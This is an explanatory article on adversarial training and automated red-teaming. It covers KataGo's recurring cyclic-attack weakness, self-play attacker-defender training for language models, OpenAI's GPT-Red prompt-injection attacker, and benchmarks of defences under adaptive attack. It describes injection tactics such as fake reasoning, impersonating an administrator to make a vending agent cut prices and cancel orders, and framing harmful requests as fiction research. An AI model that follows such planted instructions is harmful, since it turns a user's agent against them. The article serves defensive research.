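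This tested only the architecture, since the transformer had no adversarial training. By the researchers' measure, the attacker had used more than four times as much computing power as the defender, including the training it inherited. But the transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, and judged the position correctly when the researchers changed one stone to break the ring. This is hard to explain unless the transformer has the same blind spot.

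| Defence | Rounds of retraining | Old attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | New attacker's compute, relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Ongoing for about 17 months | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Repeated attack and retraining | 9 | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

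### Why the weakness keeps returning

A KataGo developer offered an explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research. Rings can differ in size, in what they enclose, in how many empty points touch each group and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them for the network to learn from. Self-play rarely produces rings, and what the network learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over to rings well enough. Each attacker finds one or two of the many gaps, and its training gives it no incentive to find others.

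The developer thinks the gift attack has a different cause. The shape it uses is common and nearly always harmless, and the rule against repetition almost never matters. The network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule does, so it has probably learned to ignore the rule.

On this account, retraining fixes some variations of the attack, but there are too many to fix one at a time. Humans find the variations easy because they have the general idea of a ring that an opponent can surround. Retraining does seem to affect the right part of the network. When Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, a few channels in one layer responded very differently depending on whether the stone completed a ring. Adversarial training changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did, but what KataGo learned was still too narrow to handle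 the next attacker's rings.

The transformer result is evidence against some people's suspicion that only convolutional networks fail this way, and one commenter on *Beyond the Board* who had shared that suspicion withdrew it. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the failure. They also cite a hybrid of the two designs that was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. Of the remaining explanations, they mainly suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about rings. Training against a varied population of opponents might help.

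The more serious reply is that nobody has put enough resources into defence. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more adversarial training would make exploiting KataGo require too much compute, because attacking the repaired networks already took more compute for each gain in win rate. Tseng and colleagues also think that a large enough collection of attacks might work, because KataGo needs little compute to learn to beat any fixed attacker. They suggest reducing the compute needed to find attacks, for example through relaxed adversarial training, or getting the defender to generalise from fewer attacks.

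The two outside attackers that stalled at 4% and 5% are the best evidence for this optimism. But the original cyclic attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. A stalled attacker might succeed with more training time or a different starting point, and the 42% win rate at 65,536 visits shows that better attacks on the same defender existed.

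### KataGo and related work since 2024

The strongest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that same month. KataGo's project page now lists a still larger network, released in April 2026, as its strongest. Current versions may be harder or easier to exploit than the win rates above suggest.

A well-publicised human victory over KataGo doesn't settle the matter either. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program by two games to one in July 2026. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that Shin began with a two-stone handicap and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Its account of the second game credits a well-chosen opening and an accurate endgame, and doesn't mention a cyclic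 attack.

Newer work found a similar pattern in simulated robots. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents take turns revising attacks on a humanoid robot and defences against them. Attacks stopped the undefended robot from reaching its goal in 30 of 40 runs. When the researchers tested defences against those successful attacks, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs. Defences fixed particular failures, but later attacks targeted the defences, and some types of attack remained unsolved.

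### What carries over to language models

The Go results strengthen the case for testing language models with held-out and adaptive attacks. Old attackers won about 3% of games against the retrained programs, while the strongest new attackers won most of their games at 4,096 visits. Even a new attacker's low success rate can mislead, because the attacker may be weak, as in the middle rounds.

Developers of other AI models, like those of Go programs, release a fixed model that attackers can then study for as long as they like. *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated test of defences against prompt injection, makes the same argument about detectors retrained on its attacks, since the attacker can run its search again. Pelrine's wins also suggest a risk that people can learn a strategy from an automated attacker and use it on systems that the attacker was never run against.

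Other features of Go make the comparison less certain. KataGo's training games contained few rings, and it had no other source of information about them, while a language model's training data includes a great deal of text about deception, weapons and fraud. Retraining might only need to connect a refusal to a concept the model has already learned, which should generalise better than learning the concept from scratch. A language model can also decline a suspicious request or pass it to a person, whereas a Go program has to keep playing.

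Tseng and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that open-ended tasks will probably be harder than Go. The acceptable failure rate may also be far lower. A 4% failure rate against a determined attacker is good for a Go program but too high for a model asked to help with a weapon. Still, the Go results don't show that every form of repeated attack and retraining will stop improving robustness. When Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red's attackers and defenders together, the defenders' robustness on held-out tests of prompt injection rose almost steadily.

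## GPT-Red: training an attacker and its targets together

In the Go experiments, each attacker trained against a frozen program, and developers repaired the program only after the attack was complete. OpenAI's GPT-Red trains at the same time as the models it attacks, so an attack that works at one point may stop working a few training steps later. Earlier, much smaller experiments had developed most of the techniques involved and identified some ways the rewards can go wrong.

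### From a fixed target to alternating rounds

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model, the attacker, to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to judge whether the replies were offensive. The researchers first prompted the attacker for a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million such questions, 3.7% drew offensive replies. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward for offensive replies, and the rate rose above 40%. However, 78% of this attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The chatbot never changed, so the same trick kept working. Perez and colleagues suggested training the attacker and the chatbot jointly.

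*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) took a step towards this by retraining both sides in alternating rounds. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and two scoring models rated the target's replies for safety and helpfulness. The researchers then trained the attacker on the prompts that drew unsafe replies, and the target on the replies that scored well on both measures. In one case, a blunt refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so they left it out. This kept the target from learning that refusing is always good enough. After four rounds, the target, which had started with little safety training, gave unsafe replies up to 84.7% less often.

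### Self-play and its rewards

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the rounds with continuous training. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. The attacker rewrites requests, trying to disguise the half that are harmful and to make the harmless half look suspicious. The defender answers each rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.

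A judge model then labels the request and the response. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The score has one part for avoiding harmful output and another for refusing only when appropriate. If each part is worth one point, the scores are as follows.

| Request | Defender's response | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −2 | +2 |
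| Harmful | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Answers harmlessly without refusing | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Answers harmlessly | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

The harmless requests are meant to prevent over-refusal. The attacker receives a separate reward for preserving the intent of the original request, so it can't win by turning a harmless request into a harmful one.

Liu and colleagues justify self-play with a theorem about a simplified version of the game:

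$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_A,y_D)\,]$$

Here π_A and π_D are the strategies of the attacker and the defender, y_A is the attacker's prompt, and y_D is the defender's response. The judge's score r runs from −1 to 1. A negative score means an unsafe response, and a plain refusal scores zero. E is the average over the prompts and responses that the two strategies produce.

Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender could always refuse and score zero, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If the defender's responses to some prompt had a negative average score, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium. The defender therefore responds safely to every prompt.

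This guarantee depends on reaching an equilibrium over all possible prompts, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice. "Safely" also means only that the judge approves. A model that refuses everything would satisfy the guarantee too, even though it wouldn't be useful.

In experiments on one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, attacks worked on 74.2% of prompts against the original version of a 14-billion-parameter model. Training the defender on a fixed set of attacks cut this to 50.5%, and self-play cut it to 37.2%. Self-play also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic made up more than 30%. Self-play helped less against an automated attacker that planned over several turns of conversation, which still succeeded in 66% of tests, down from 76%.

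Self-play alone also made ordinary conversation worse. In comparisons with GPT-4o's answers, the original model won 36.9% of the time and the self-play version won 21.0%. Mixing ordinary examples into the training raised the win rate to 38.1% but lost some of the safety gain.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both the shared model and the zero-sum rewards. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender, so their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models. They also argue that zero-sum rewards make the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender output gibberish, which teaches the defender little about real attacks.

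AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so gibberish earns no reward. AdvGame's judge picks the better of two responses because language models compare answers more reliably than they assign absolute scores.

The judge stays fixed in these systems. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train it as a third player, but they update the three models in turn rather than simultaneously. Their defender scores −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a simple refusal and +1 for a safe and helpful response. Self-RedTeam instead scores refusing a harmful request above answering it harmlessly. TriPlay-RL's attacker loses points when its attacks resemble its earlier successful ones and gains points for beating several different models.

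After ten iterations, a standard set of jailbreak prompts succeeded against the largest defender 4.6% of the time, down from 31.5%, and the defender's scores on reasoning tests had changed little. The judge learned from the majority votes of several other models, so training can make it agree with them more often but won't correct a mistake that most of them share.

### One iteration of GPT-Red's training

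Wallace and colleagues apply self-play to AI agents that search the web, read email and write code. Their main concern is prompt injection. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained against a collection of defenders. Each iteration has seven steps:

1. Pick a task, including its conversation and files, and a defender to carry it out.
2. Pick the place where the attack will go, and give the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to post a secret key to a website.
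3. Let the attacker draft attacks and test them on the defender until it submits one.
4. Check that the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. Insert the attack into the defender's task and let the defender continue from there.
6. Score the attacker and the defender.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The tasks mostly come from the ordinary training that teaches OpenAI's models to be useful. For example, a defender might search a company's documents for customer feedback, and the attacker would rewrite one of the search results. When OpenAI adds training tasks for a new ability, it can turn those into attack scenarios too. This addresses a limitation of earlier work, in which attackers trained on narrow goals in a few settings.

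### Limits on the attacker

GPT-Red may change only one tool response, such as the text of an email the defender opens, or a small set of files. It can't edit privileged files, such as the one that holds a user's standing instructions for the agent. It is usually given the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. It can also query the defender a limited number of times, and it sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did in response, along with the probability the defender assigned to each word. An outside attacker would rarely have this much information.

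Programs and language models check that each attack follows the rules. An attack might have to match the format of the tool response it replaces, or stay within a certain length. If it replaces an image, the new image must still contain the facts the defender needs for its task. For jailbreaks, the checks reject prompts in which the attacker already supplies the forbidden material and asks only for something like a translation, because the answer would give the user no new information.

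These checks matter because the attacker will exploit any gap between the score and the real aim, as the Go attacker did when it stalled for hundreds of moves. Wallace and colleagues judged the checks highly effective, but they based this on inspection, not a measured error rate. Some attackers in their experiments learned to exploit ambiguous rules. In one case, the defender was told not to use symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Training a defender on this "failure" could teach it to refuse Chinese speakers.

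The attacker and defender have separate rewards. For a planted instruction, the attacker earns its reward if a valid attack achieves the goal. The defender earns its reward only if it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task, so it can't succeed by abandoning every task that looks suspicious. Where a program can check a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN, the rewards are often exact opposites. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful possible one. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender to lower it.

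### Testing drafts on several defenders

The attacker drafts its attacks in files and sends them to the defender through a tool. It can write code that tries many variations at once, read the results and revise the best draft. Using an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues compared revising one attack based on the defender's replies with making the same number of independent attempts. Revising succeeded at least once in a larger share of scenarios, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

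OpenAI's early runs used only one defender, and the attacker often suffered mode collapse. Adding defenders with different strengths made a single universal trick less rewarding. In one run, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. The researchers tried the attacks it had found for one defender on the other eight, and many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's specific weaknesses.

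### Frozen and trained attackers

The best evidence for self-play itself comes from a smaller controlled experiment. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. The first was a frozen language model prompted to attack. The second was also frozen but could test its drafts on the defender. The third learned throughout the run. In each task, the defender had instructions from a trusted source, and the attacker wrote a less trusted message to try to make the defender break those instructions.

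Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. The attacker's success rate rose as it discovered a strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. The attacker started with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and moved on to more elaborate attacks. Its later versions were better against nearly every version of the defender, including old ones, so it was not just forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones.

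This experiment isolates the effect of the attacker's training much better than any comparison between finished products can. But it covers only direct prompt injection, in which the attack arrives as a message in the conversation, and its defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models. The held-out tests used existing attacks rather than new attackers trained against the finished defenders.

### The 2025 prompt-injection competition

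To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI used scenarios from a public competition in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models from nine developers for a share of $40,000. They planted text in something an agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. The attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, usually, leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

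The participants made about 272,000 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

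Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten the weaker models rarely worked on the strongest, but the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. One group of nearly identical attacks, in which the attacker told the agent it was in a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These results support training against strong defenders, since attacks that beat them tend to reveal weaknesses that many models share.

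Wallace and colleagues removed the human attacks from the scenarios and had other attackers write new ones against GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the human participants. It did much better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did best.

The comparison probably favors GPT-Red somewhat. It had trained against OpenAI's earlier models, while the participants divided their time among 13 models with hidden names. The competition also included GPT-5.1 only in its final wave. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

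GPT-Red's most striking discovery was an attack disguised as the defender's own reasoning. The defender reads the planted text, treats it as a conclusion it has already reached, and acts on it. Wallace and colleagues call the attack independently novel at the time GPT-Red found it, but human participants in the competition came up with it too. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified there, at 4.3% per attempt. GPT-Red therefore seems to find attacks that human experts could also think of, but it can keep searching without tiring, which would still be very useful for training.

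GPT-Red also worked against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices through a messaging app. GPT-Red practised on a simulation without knowing all the details of the real agent. It then impersonated a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

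### GPT-5.6's results

After this self-play, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on many tasks, including attacks generated by GPT-Red. It had trained each main model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from weaker versions of the attacker. The table gives the main results.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks on the competition scenarios | GPT-Red, testing drafts on GPT-5.6 | Under 4% succeeded, averaged over attempts |
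| Replay of the competition's recorded attacks | People | None succeeded |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole type of task kept out of training | Mostly GPT-Red | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| Fake reasoning in direct messages | An attacker specialising in this trick | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The replay initially showed one successful attack, but a person checked it and found a grading mistake. The perfect score is good, but the attacks were old and could not adapt to GPT-5.6. OpenAI also had access to some of the relevant data, because the organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models. Wallace and colleagues treat the human attacks as held out from training.

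The tests in the third row are harder. For one of them, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For another, it left all coding tasks out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted most of the attacks in these tests, so its resistance generalized beyond the examples it trained on. But in the test where it did worst, nearly half of the attacks succeeded. Some of the apparent failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from reaching 100%.

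The gap between direct and planted attacks also appears in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that results added to the card in August showed few failures on attacks sent directly through chat, but higher success rates for attacks arriving through tools and outside content. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is for direct messages, so it is weak evidence of how safely GPT-5.6 can read a stranger's email.

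### How much of the gain comes from GPT-Red

GPT-5.6 is newer and more capable than GPT-5.1, and its training differed in ways other than exposure to GPT-Red. Any of these differences could have made it harder to fool. A clean test would train a second GPT-5.6 in the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks. That would be very expensive, and the published results compare successive models instead.

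The competition offers some evidence on whether capability alone could explain the gain. Attacks succeeded only slightly less often against models that scored higher on a difficult science test, and the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability. However, a new generation of models can become much more robust without GPT-Red. Of the replayed attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, Google's next model, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

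Together with the controlled experiment, this makes it likely that GPT-Red's attacks caused a good part of the improvement, though exactly how much is unknown. The improvement on fake-reasoning attacks is the easiest to credit to training against GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 failed on nearly all of them despite substantial robustness training of other kinds.

A more serious problem is that GPT-Red was used both to train GPT-5.6 and for much of its testing. Five of the six benchmarks for direct prompt injection came from OpenAI's automated attackers. GPT-5.6 also improved on the sixth, Tensor Trust, which came from an online game in which people tried to break each other's defences. In the repeat of the competition, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's own attacks. GPT-Red could revise its drafts in response to GPT-5.6's behaviour, which made this adaptive attack a much better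 test than replaying old attacks. But GPT-Red had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5, so it had not had the same chance to learn from GPT-5.6.

The repaired Go programs also looked safe at this stage, before researchers trained new attackers against them. GPT-5.6 may hold up better because it learned from a wider range of attacks, but an attack success rate below 4% does not show that it would withstand newly trained attackers. OpenAI could test this by continuing to train GPT-Red against a frozen GPT-5.6, with a large budget, and measuring how far the success rate climbs. It would presumably do some of this when preparing the attacker for its next model.

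Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks using images, and attacks that unfold over several turns. Robustness to single messages may not carry over to multi-turn attacks, since a multi-turn attacker still beat Self-RedTeam in most tests.

The results may also understate GPT-5.6's safety in use. The repeated competition tested the model without the additional safeguards it has in a product, and GPT-Red knew more about its target than most criminals would. An attacker who has to guess what an agent is working on, and can't watch it fail, will probably succeed less often per attempt, but may also be able to send the same message to a million inboxes.

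### The safety flywheel and later models

Wallace and colleagues hope the method will work as a "flywheel", in which each improvement makes the next one easier. A more robust model gives the attacker a harder opponent to learn from, and a stronger attacker then produces better training data for the next model. The results so far cover only a few generations of models, and they write that robustness "remains far from solved".

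Perez and colleagues explained in 2022 why such a race might favour either side. An outside attacker needs only one success, while the developer has to defend against every attack. But the developer can attack its own model before anyone else, with unlimited queries and full access to its internals. GPT-Red makes good use of several of these advantages. It is also reusable, so OpenAI can spread the cost of training it over many models, whereas the Go researchers trained another expensive attacker in every round.

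Progress could slow as defenders become more robust, because reinforcement learning is inefficient when the attacker almost never wins and so gets little information about what works. Training against a mix of weaker and stronger defenders helps, because the attacker still wins some of the time, but it may also pull the attacker back towards tricks that only work on the weaker ones. Wallace and colleagues expect robust defenders to provide a better learning signal, and their controlled runs support this up to the level of robustness those defenders reached.

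OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, says that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6, to difficult requests from real use and from human red teams. It also refuses fewer harmless requests, so the improvement doesn't come from greater overall caution. These comparisons are encouraging, but they cover harmful requests from users and don't show whether GPT-6 Astra is better at ignoring instructions planted in an email, which is what GPT-Red mainly trained for.

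OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more guarded about the model's own behaviour. In a revision published six days after the original, OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It advises reading the results alongside the remaining failures and the evidence that the model can sometimes recognise an evaluation. Evaluation recognition is largely separate from the problem GPT-Red addresses, because a planted instruction can work whether or not the defender suspects a test.

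## Hardened models against attackers they were not trained on

Developers usually rate an automated attacker by how often it succeeds. If they retrain a model on its attacks, they also need the model to resist other attackers, and the success rate is a poor guide to that. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which use reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small language model working as an agent, on 560 simulated tasks. Each task paired an ordinary user request with an attacker's goal, such as a payment to the attacker's account.

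PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each collection of attacks, then tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different suite, using three attacks that neither copy had seen. One was a fixed set of injections. In the other two, which were adaptive, a language model rewrote each injection up to about 250 times in response to what the agent did. The most successful attack worked on 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

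He and colleagues ran the comparison in four setups, with two models and two ways of retraining. In three of them, PISmith's larger collection produced the less robust model. The evidence is weaker than three out of four suggests, because outside the setup described above the gaps are only one or two tasks each, with one task worth 2.5 percentage points. The finding rests mainly on the eight-task gap in that setup. This is enough to show that a larger collection of attacks can be worse to train on, but not how often this happens.

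### Why attackers repeat themselves

The likely explanation is mode collapse, in which the attacker repeats a few successful tricks. If training rewards an old trick as much as a new one, it doesn't push the attacker to find new ones. The attacker can apply one trick to hundreds of tasks, and a defender that trains on the results may learn to resist only that trick.

One remedy is to reward attacks for differing from each other, but if the reward depends on wording, the attacker can earn it without finding new tricks. When RL-Hammer used such a reward, the attacker changed capital letters, rephrased sentences and added irrelevant text while keeping the same trick. PISmith rewards randomness in the choice of words, but relaxes this once attacks start to succeed. Neither reward measures whether attacks use different tricks. For example, an injection about an invoice and another about a calendar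 may share few words, yet both work by claiming that the user's task is already finished.

He and colleagues instead had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then condensed the descriptions into a "dictionary" of common strategies. A second language model scored how completely the dictionary explained a new attack, from 0 to 1. To test the two older tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, they built dictionaries from each tool's attacks as training went on and applied them to the fixed set of unseen injections. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, while PISmith's stalled or fell after the first 50 of 250 training steps. Both tools still found successful attacks, but few used strategies that would help with the unseen ones. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, so the exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

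Their own attacker, also called PIPETTE, turns this measurement into a reward:

$$r = s\,(1-e)$$

Here s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and e is how well the current dictionary explains it. A successful attack gets a bonus close to 1 if its strategy is new and almost nothing if it rewords an old one. A failed attack gets no bonus, however original it is. The attacker receives this bonus on top of its ordinary reward for success. The researchers rebuild the dictionary every 25 steps and keep the old strategies in it, so the attacker can't collect the bonus again by cycling back to them.

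PIPETTE's attacker broke 70.54% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and found 8,299 attacks, more than either older tool. After the researchers retrained the model on these attacks by the same method as before, the most effective of the three unseen attacks succeeded on 20% of tasks. Training on PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust model in all four setups. PIPETTE's attack collections were also the largest, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity.

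### Keeping the agent useful

Retraining on attacks can also make an agent abandon ordinary tasks. Before retraining, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of these tasks when no attack was present. After it learned to imitate correct behaviour on attacks from the two older tools, it completed about 16%.

PIPETTE's retraining method makes the agent reason through two checks before each action: whether the text it has just read contains instructions, and whether every action it plans serves the user's request. The method also scores each word the agent writes by comparing how likely that word would be under an instruction to ignore the injection with how likely it would be under an instruction to obey it. This gives more precise feedback than a single score for the whole task, which is zero whether the agent obeys the attacker or gives up.

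The table shows the complete system's results on the three models that faced adaptive attacks. Success rates are shares of the 40 test tasks, and the two figures in each cell are for the two adaptive attacks.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ordinary tasks completed before | Ordinary tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5%, 17.5% | 0%, 2.5% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
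| Qwen3.6-27B | 40%, 70% | 2.5%, 5% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50%, 92.5% | 5%, 10% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

Each model's ordinary performance changed by one task out of 97, so the method avoided the usual loss. But under attack, Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task less often after retraining, in 87.5% to 90% of cases compared with 97.5% before.

The robustness figures are impressive but come from only 40 tasks. Even if the tasks had been chosen at random, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. The researchers instead chose tasks on which simpler attacks had already beaten an undefended Qwen3-4B. This makes the test harder than average, but its rates don't estimate how often attacks would work across all tasks. The attacking models were also small, and their instructions included nothing about how the defence worked. Most importantly, the researchers ran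 only one round of attack and retraining. They did not train a new attacker against the finished model, the method that defeated the hardened Go programs.

### Attack variety under joint training

Training attacker and defender together made attacks more varied in Liu and colleagues' self-play experiments. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) had less success in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their system, AdvGRPO, switches between updating the attacker and the defender every ten steps. With their larger attacker, the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of widely shared jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suspect that the defender did worse on these jailbreaks because the attacker it trained against had relied on too few kinds of attack.

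Bullwinkel and colleagues studied this narrowing in attackers that trained alone against a fixed model, GPT-4.1, so their measurements don't show how much of it occurs in joint training. These attackers almost always presented a harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. With a bonus for less predictable wording, they also used documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but they still hid the request inside a respectable project. The bonus also cut the attackers' success rate from 84% to 73%. Another technique for keeping word choice unpredictable changed almost nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude, as He and colleagues do, that the reward has to depend on strategy.

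Training against a stronger attacker also helped. The defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker was safer on all four tests than the one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker. However, it answered fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On one set of these, the original model answered 99.2%, the defender trained against the smaller attacker 95.6%, and the one trained against the larger attacker 88.8%.

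### Counting techniques instead of successes

These research groups each defined variety differently, so their attackers are hard to compare. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) proposes a common measure called technique coverage. It is based on a published taxonomy of 34 techniques for writing prompt injections, grouped into six classes and divided into 132 sub-techniques. Coverage is the share of these categories in which an attacker succeeds at least once.

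A short inequality shows why gaps in coverage matter:

$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in C} R_c$$

C is the set of all classes of attack, S is the set of classes that a test tries, and R_c is the share of scenarios in which the model withstands the best attack of class c. The right-hand side is the model's robustness, which is determined by the class it withstands least often. The test measures the left-hand side, which overstates the model's robustness unless S includes that class.

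Their attacker, AutoPI, needs no training. It writes an injection for every sub-technique, then uses feedback from a judge to rewrite the ones that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques, while none of the attackers they compared it with exceeded 65%. Coverage is also a limited measure, because it includes only techniques that somebody has already listed and counts a technique in full if it works once, in one scenario.

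A search for attacks can succeed more often yet find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which a search that only refined its best attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. They also cite direct evidence that training on narrow attacks can weaken a model's defences. When researchers added machine-generated attacks based on two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Similarly, when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in the output of its tools, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted into the conversation.

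### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of defences against unfamiliar attackers. A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against fixed lists of known attacks. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had reported 2%.

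The automated attacks worked in rounds, proposing inputs, scoring the results and using the best inputs to write the next batch. One version trained the attacker with reinforcement learning and let it read the methods section of the paper describing the defence. In another, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks from a large pool. More than 500 human attackers also competed for $20,000 in prizes. The table gives the results of the automated attacks. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters were tested on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the 76% for MELON is for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

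| Approach | Defence | Success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI Detector | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | Worked in every case |
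| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

The tests differ, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences, but they show that a fixed list of attacks can reveal little about how robust a model is. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted every attack on one standard list, but adaptive search beat it in 75% of scenarios.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the defences most like attacking and retraining in rounds, but their developers trained them mainly on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on such attacks had already failed for image classifiers. Creating new attacks during training gave image classifiers meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks than against repeated rounds.

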